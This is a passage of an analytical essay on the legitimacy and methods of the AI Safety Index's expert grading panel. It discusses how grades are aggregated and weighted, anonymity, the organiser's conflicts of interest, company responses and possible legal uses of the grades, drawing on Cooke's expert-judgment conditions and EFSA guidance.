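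A grade also combines an estimate with a standard. Suppose two graders both think there is a 70% chance that a company's tests would reveal a dangerous ability. One considers that good for such a new field and gives a B. The other thinks that missing the danger three times in ten is unacceptable and gives a D. An IDEA discussion about the tests wouldn't bring their grades closer, because they already agree on how likely the tests are to work.

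Organisers could ask for the two parts separately. Graders would first estimate the chance that the tests work, using the four-step question and a discussion, much as SaferAI's panels did. They would then give the minimum chance they require for each letter grade. Organisers could use the first answers to see whether graders disagree about the evidence, and the second to see whether some are simply stricter. Each grade would take more work, so a panel of volunteers could probably do this for only a few indicators, such as tests for biological and cyber risks.

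## What gives a panel's verdict legitimacy?

Suppose four former employees of an AI company meet in secret and give it an F for Risk Assessment. They know the company's tests well, and the F is correct. But outsiders have no reason to accept the grade, because the four publish neither their names nor their reasons, and the company can't reply.

Suppose nine companies agree on a panel, a set of rules and a body of evidence before anyone gives a grade. Each company checks the facts about itself, and the panel publishes its reasons. One company has faked its test results, so it gets a B when it deserves a D. The B is wrong, but the other companies and the public had good reason to accept the procedure that produced it.

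A verdict is *legitimate* if the people it affects have reason to accept how the panel reached it, even if they dislike the result. For the AI Safety Index, these people include the companies, the graders and anyone who relies on the grades. Whether they actually accept the verdict doesn't determine its legitimacy, since a company may praise or reject the procedure because of the grade it got, whether or not the procedure was fair.

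### Four conditions for expert judgment

Roger Cooke, who developed the classical model, proposed four conditions that any scientific method of using expert judgment should meet. Cooke and Goossens (2008), in *TU Delft expert judgment data base*, define them roughly as follows:

- Scrutability/accountability: "All data, including experts' names and assessments" are open to peer review, and competent reviewers can reproduce the results.
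- Empirical control: experts' quantitative assessments undergo "empirical quality controls".
- Neutrality: the method of combining and evaluating opinions encourages experts "to state their true opinions" and doesn't bias the results.
- Fairness: nobody prejudges the experts before processing their assessments.

These definitions are narrower than their names suggest. Fairness means fairness to the experts, not to the companies they grade. Neutrality concerns the method of combining opinions, so a one-sided panel could meet it. Scrutability requires peer review, which can be confidential. A panel could therefore meet all four conditions and still give companies reason to object.

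Cooke and Goossens also expect the parties to commit to a method before they know its result. Anyone who later rejects the result has to show that the method broke some necessary condition. The companies in the Index never made such a commitment, so they are freer to object.

The Index doesn't meet the condition of empirical control, because the Future of Life Institute doesn't test its graders on seed questions, which have known answers. Where suitable seed questions don't exist, Cooke and Goossens advise organisers to pursue a different goal. One is a *census*, which describes the range of views among experts. In a census, a panellist on a panel of five whose opinion is rare might get a weight of 1/100 instead of 1/5. Another is *political consensus*, in which each interest group supplies the same number of experts and all experts count equally.

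The Index's grades are best understood as the opinions of seven well-informed people whom the institute chose. These graders are not a representative sample of AI experts, and no company or government appoints any of them.

The UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024) is closer to political consensus. Representatives of 30 countries, the European Union, the OECD and the United Nations advise its chair, Yoshua Bengio, and the report can record dissenting views. But it is meant to summarise the science, not to grade companies. If each company appointed a grader to the Index, those graders would be judging their employers' competitors.

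### Should individual grades stay secret?

The Future of Life Institute publishes the evidence sheets, the graders' names, the companies' survey answers and many of the graders' comments, though it doesn't say which grader made each comment. Readers can therefore check much of the evidence, but they can't reproduce the domain scores because the institute doesn't publish the individual grades.

Secrecy can help graders be candid. They work in the same small field as the people they judge, and a professor who wants access to a company's models, or jobs there for her students, may hesitate to give it an F under her own name. A company could also sue the harshest grader or campaign publicly against them. Secrecy protects graders from this pressure, but it also protects a grader who marks a company down because of a grudge.

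It also makes exaggeration harder to detect. Suppose four graders give a company a C, a C+, a B− and a B, which average 2.5. The fifth thinks it deserves a D+ (1.3). If she gives a D+, the average is 2.26. If she gives an F, it is 2.0, which is closer to the 1.3 she believes is right. Under a plain average, she therefore gains by misstating her opinion, which violates the neutrality condition. The median would be a C+ either way. Nobody has shown that any Index grader has done this, but outsiders cannot check.

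The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) advises the European Union on risks in food. Under a model protocol in its *Guidance on Expert Knowledge Elicitation in Food and Feed Safety Risk Assessment* (2014), organisers publish the experts' names and individual assessments, but not who gave which assessment. They keep that link in their own records, where reviewers can see it. Experts can see their own scores, and the final report includes their anonymised reasons and any complaints they make about the result.

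EFSA's guidance covers only numerical estimates, such as how fast bacteria multiply during transport, but its way of protecting experts would work for letter grades too. Anonymised data can also be enough for serious criticism. Cooke and Goossens offered other researchers their panels' data without the experts' names, and critics could still use it to test performance weights.

The institute has several options:

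| What it could publish | What readers could check | Risk for graders |
|---|---|---|
| Averages only | Almost nothing about disagreement | Low |
| Averages, number of graders and range | Whether the panel was split | Low, but higher on very small panels |
| All grades for each company and domain, without names | Spread, median and the effect of one extreme grade | Fairly low |
| The same, with a fixed code for each grader | Each grader's severity and influence | Higher, because the domains someone graded may reveal who they are |
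| Grades with names | All of the above, and whether ties to a company affected a grade | Highest |

Even a range can reveal more than the institute intends. If three graders average 2.0 and their grades run from 1.0 to 3.0, the remaining grade must be 2.0. But the present system can reveal individual grades too. In summer 2025, xAI's score of 0.00 for Risk Assessment showed that everyone who graded it in that domain gave it an F.

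Publishing all the grades without names or codes would show readers how far the panel disagreed, at little risk to the graders. An outside statistician could confidentially examine which grades came from the same person and report whether any one person was unusually severe or decided a close ranking. Together these steps would largely meet the scrutability condition as Cooke and Goossens word it.

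### An advocacy group as organiser

The institute chooses the graders, the indicators and the evidence, and it also campaigns on the issues that the Index covers. According to TIME, the institute's 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training large AI models drew more than 30,000 signatures. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, wants an "FDA for AI", a regulator that would have to approve models before companies could sell them. Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, quotes Sabina Nong, who led the evidence-gathering for the 2026 edition, as calling corporate self-governance "in itself inadequate". Axios expressed reservations about the Index because the institute has a record of advocacy and several graders share concerns about advanced AI.

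None of this shows that the staff chose evidence unfairly. Nong was speaking after months of reading about companies that had weakened their promises, so the evidence may have shaped her opinion. xAI got an F in 2026 even though its founder, Elon Musk, had supported the institute in its early years (The Star, *AI companies' safety practices fail to meet global standards, study shows*, 2025). Still, a company that opposes new regulation has reason to worry when an organisation that campaigns for regulation compiles the evidence against it.

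The conflict is clearest in the indicator for whether a company has endorsed the October 2025 statement against developing superintelligence. *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) reports that the institute itself enlisted public figures, including Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, to sign it. Z.ai's chief executive signed. At Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, between four and six current employees signed, but no leaders did.

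This indicator can affect a close ranking. If graders weight the ten indicators of Information Sharing equally, raising one from an F to an A adds 0.4 to a company's domain score and 0.07 to its overall score. Z.ai finished 0.01 ahead of Alibaba Cloud, which neither endorsed the statement nor answered the institute's survey (another of the ten indicators). Both companies got a D for Information Sharing, so their domain scores probably differed by less than 0.3. But a difference of 0.29 would still add 0.05 to the overall score, which is more than Z.ai's lead, so its fifth place may depend on these two indicators.

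The institute defends the grades by saying that independent experts set them and are free to give any indicator no weight. It publishes the evidence sheets, applies the same search rules to every company and lets companies add information through the survey. *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that the institute called the participation of five companies a "win for transparency".

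The published sheets are the strongest part of this defence, because anyone can check whether the source supports a claim. But readers can't easily see what staff left out. EFSA's *Transparency in Risk Assessment* (2009) addresses this problem with principles for deciding which data to include or exclude. The graders' independence also helps less if they all rely on the same selection of evidence.

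EFSA has three groups do the work that the institute does alone. A working group defines the problem, a steering group selects the experts and the method, and an elicitation group questions the experts. The steering group then checks whether the elicitation went as planned. EFSA's *Public Consultation on the Draft Guidance on Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (2013) announced a consultation that let outsiders criticise the procedure before it was final.

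The institute could let a university or a scientific academy choose the graders and ask for public comments on the indicators. It could also drop the superintelligence indicator, or at least disclose its interest in it. The grading sheet describes the statement as an open letter backed by a broad coalition and doesn't mention the institute's role. But a completely disinterested organiser may be hard to find. Companies and governments have interests in the result, and organisations without a view on AI safety have little reason to pay for grading it.

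### Are unequal weights fair?

Cooke's fairness condition permits unequal weights if they depend on how experts perform. A famous professor could get double weight for doing better on seed questions, as long as everyone had the same chance to earn it, but giving it to her because of her reputation would prejudge the others.

Assigning graders to domains is harder to reconcile with the condition that experts not be prejudged. A grader who isn't assigned to Governance & Accountability has a weight of zero there before she has judged anything. When an expert protests that she isn't the best person to answer a question, Cooke and Goossens recommend replying that nobody knows who the best experts are. But every organiser has to decide whom to invite, and asking a lawyer to grade virology tests just to avoid prejudging her would be unfair to the companies.

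Experts may also resent getting a weight of zero after doing the work. Cooke and Goossens reply that a zero weight doesn't mean an expert's knowledge has no value, only that other experts have already contributed it. This is plausible for a panel of volcanologists with similar training, but much less so for a safety panel, where a lawyer with zero weight may be the only member who understood the whistleblowing policy.

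The most important question for the companies is when the organisers choose the weights. Suppose three graders give company X a B, a C and a D, and company Y a C−, a C and a B−. With equal weights, Y leads by 2.13 to 2.00. If the first grader gets half the weight and the others a quarter each, X leads by 2.25 to 2.03. An organiser who has already seen the grades could pick whichever result she prefers and find a respectable reason for it. If she publishes the weighting rule before the grading starts, neither company can reasonably accuse her of this.

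Equal weights are easier to defend to companies because they leave the organiser less room for manipulation. Cooke and Goossens have no scientific objection to equal weights if the combined judgments are well calibrated, but nobody has measured their calibration for the Index.

### How companies respond

Companies have said little publicly about their grades. When TIME asked about the first edition in December 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI didn't respond, and TIME couldn't reach Z.ai. After the winter 2025 edition, Google DeepMind said it would keep innovating on safety and governance as its models improved. The Star reported that xAI replied "Legacy media lies", apparently automatically. The American Bazaar quoted an OpenAI spokesperson as saying that the company shares its safety frameworks, evaluations and research to help raise industry standards. None of these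 replies disputes a particular finding, but Mistral made a more specific complaint in 2026, that the method penalises open models.

A company can answer the Index's survey without accepting the Index as legitimate, because refusing to answer can lower its grade. Tegmark sees the survey as a sign that companies take the Index seriously. He told Axios that it was "already having an impact in internal discussions" and that companies had shown little interest at first. Five companies answered in winter 2025 and five in 2026, with Meta joining and xAI dropping out.

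### Should companies see the findings first?

The institute's account of its 2026 method does not mention letting companies check the evidence sheets or contest the findings before publication. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by contrast, has let companies dispute draft scores.

A check would catch simple mistakes. In the 2026 report, the institute announces eight companies but lists nine, and it prints two different overall grades for OpenAI. Errors in more serious claims could hurt a company's reputation. The panel criticised Anthropic, for example, over a reported link between its AI and a strike on a school in Iran, and Alibaba Cloud over retaliation against a whistleblower. The institute includes some replies that companies have made elsewhere, such as Z.ai's and Alibaba Cloud's denials of military ties, but a company that first reads a criticism on publication day can't reply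 to it in the report.

Letting companies correct the evidence could also make the grades less accurate, because companies have no reason to point out errors in their favour. Suppose five errors in a company's sheets each raise its score by 0.05 and five others each lower it by 0.05, so that they cancel out. If the company corrects only the five that lower its score, the score ends up 0.25 too high. Large companies also have more resources to check their sheets carefully than small ones do.

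The institute could reduce this bias by publishing the draft sheets and inviting corrections from anyone, including independent researchers and competitors. Staff would check the corrections before the graders saw the sheets, so companies could dispute facts but not negotiate grades. Each company could then publish a short reply beside its results. This would add perhaps two or three weeks, which matters because a company may release a new model in that time.

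### If grades had legal consequences

At present, a bad grade mainly harms a company's reputation. Suppose a government refused contracts to any company with an overall score below 1.0, a D. A company that deserved exactly 1.0 would lose its contracts about half the time because of chance disagreement between graders.

With five graders per domain, a company's overall score has a standard error of about 0.17 if, as before, grades differ by 0.6 and the correlation between domains is 0.3. To keep the chance of wrongly punishing a company that deserves a 1.0 at or below 5%, the government should act only on scores below 0.72 (1.0 − 1.645 × 0.17). Under this cutoff, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral would have lost their contracts in July 2026, while Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud would have kept theirs.

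But this margin doesn't allow for a panel that happens to be strict. If graders' severity has a standard deviation of 0.3 and the same five people grade every domain, the standard error rises to about 0.22 and the cut-off falls to 0.64. xAI, with 0.65, would then keep its contracts too. A lower cut-off protects companies from unfair punishment, but it also lets more unsafe companies keep their contracts.

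Companies would also need to know in advance what the law required, so graders could no longer choose their own weights for the indicators. The panel would have to give reasons for every failing grade, and an independent body would have to hear appeals. That body would need to see who gave which grade, even if the public didn't. In the United States, a penalty that depended on refusing to endorse a political statement would probably violate the First Amendment, so the panel would have to drop the superintelligence indicator.

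Public evidence would also often be too weak to justify a penalty. The Index can give a company an F for publishing nothing about its tests, but a government that wants to punish the company for not testing should first demand its records. Volunteers with ten days to grade could hardly do all this.

A regulator could instead use the grades only to decide which companies to inspect first. A mistaken F would then lead to an inspection, and any penalty would depend on what the inspectors found.
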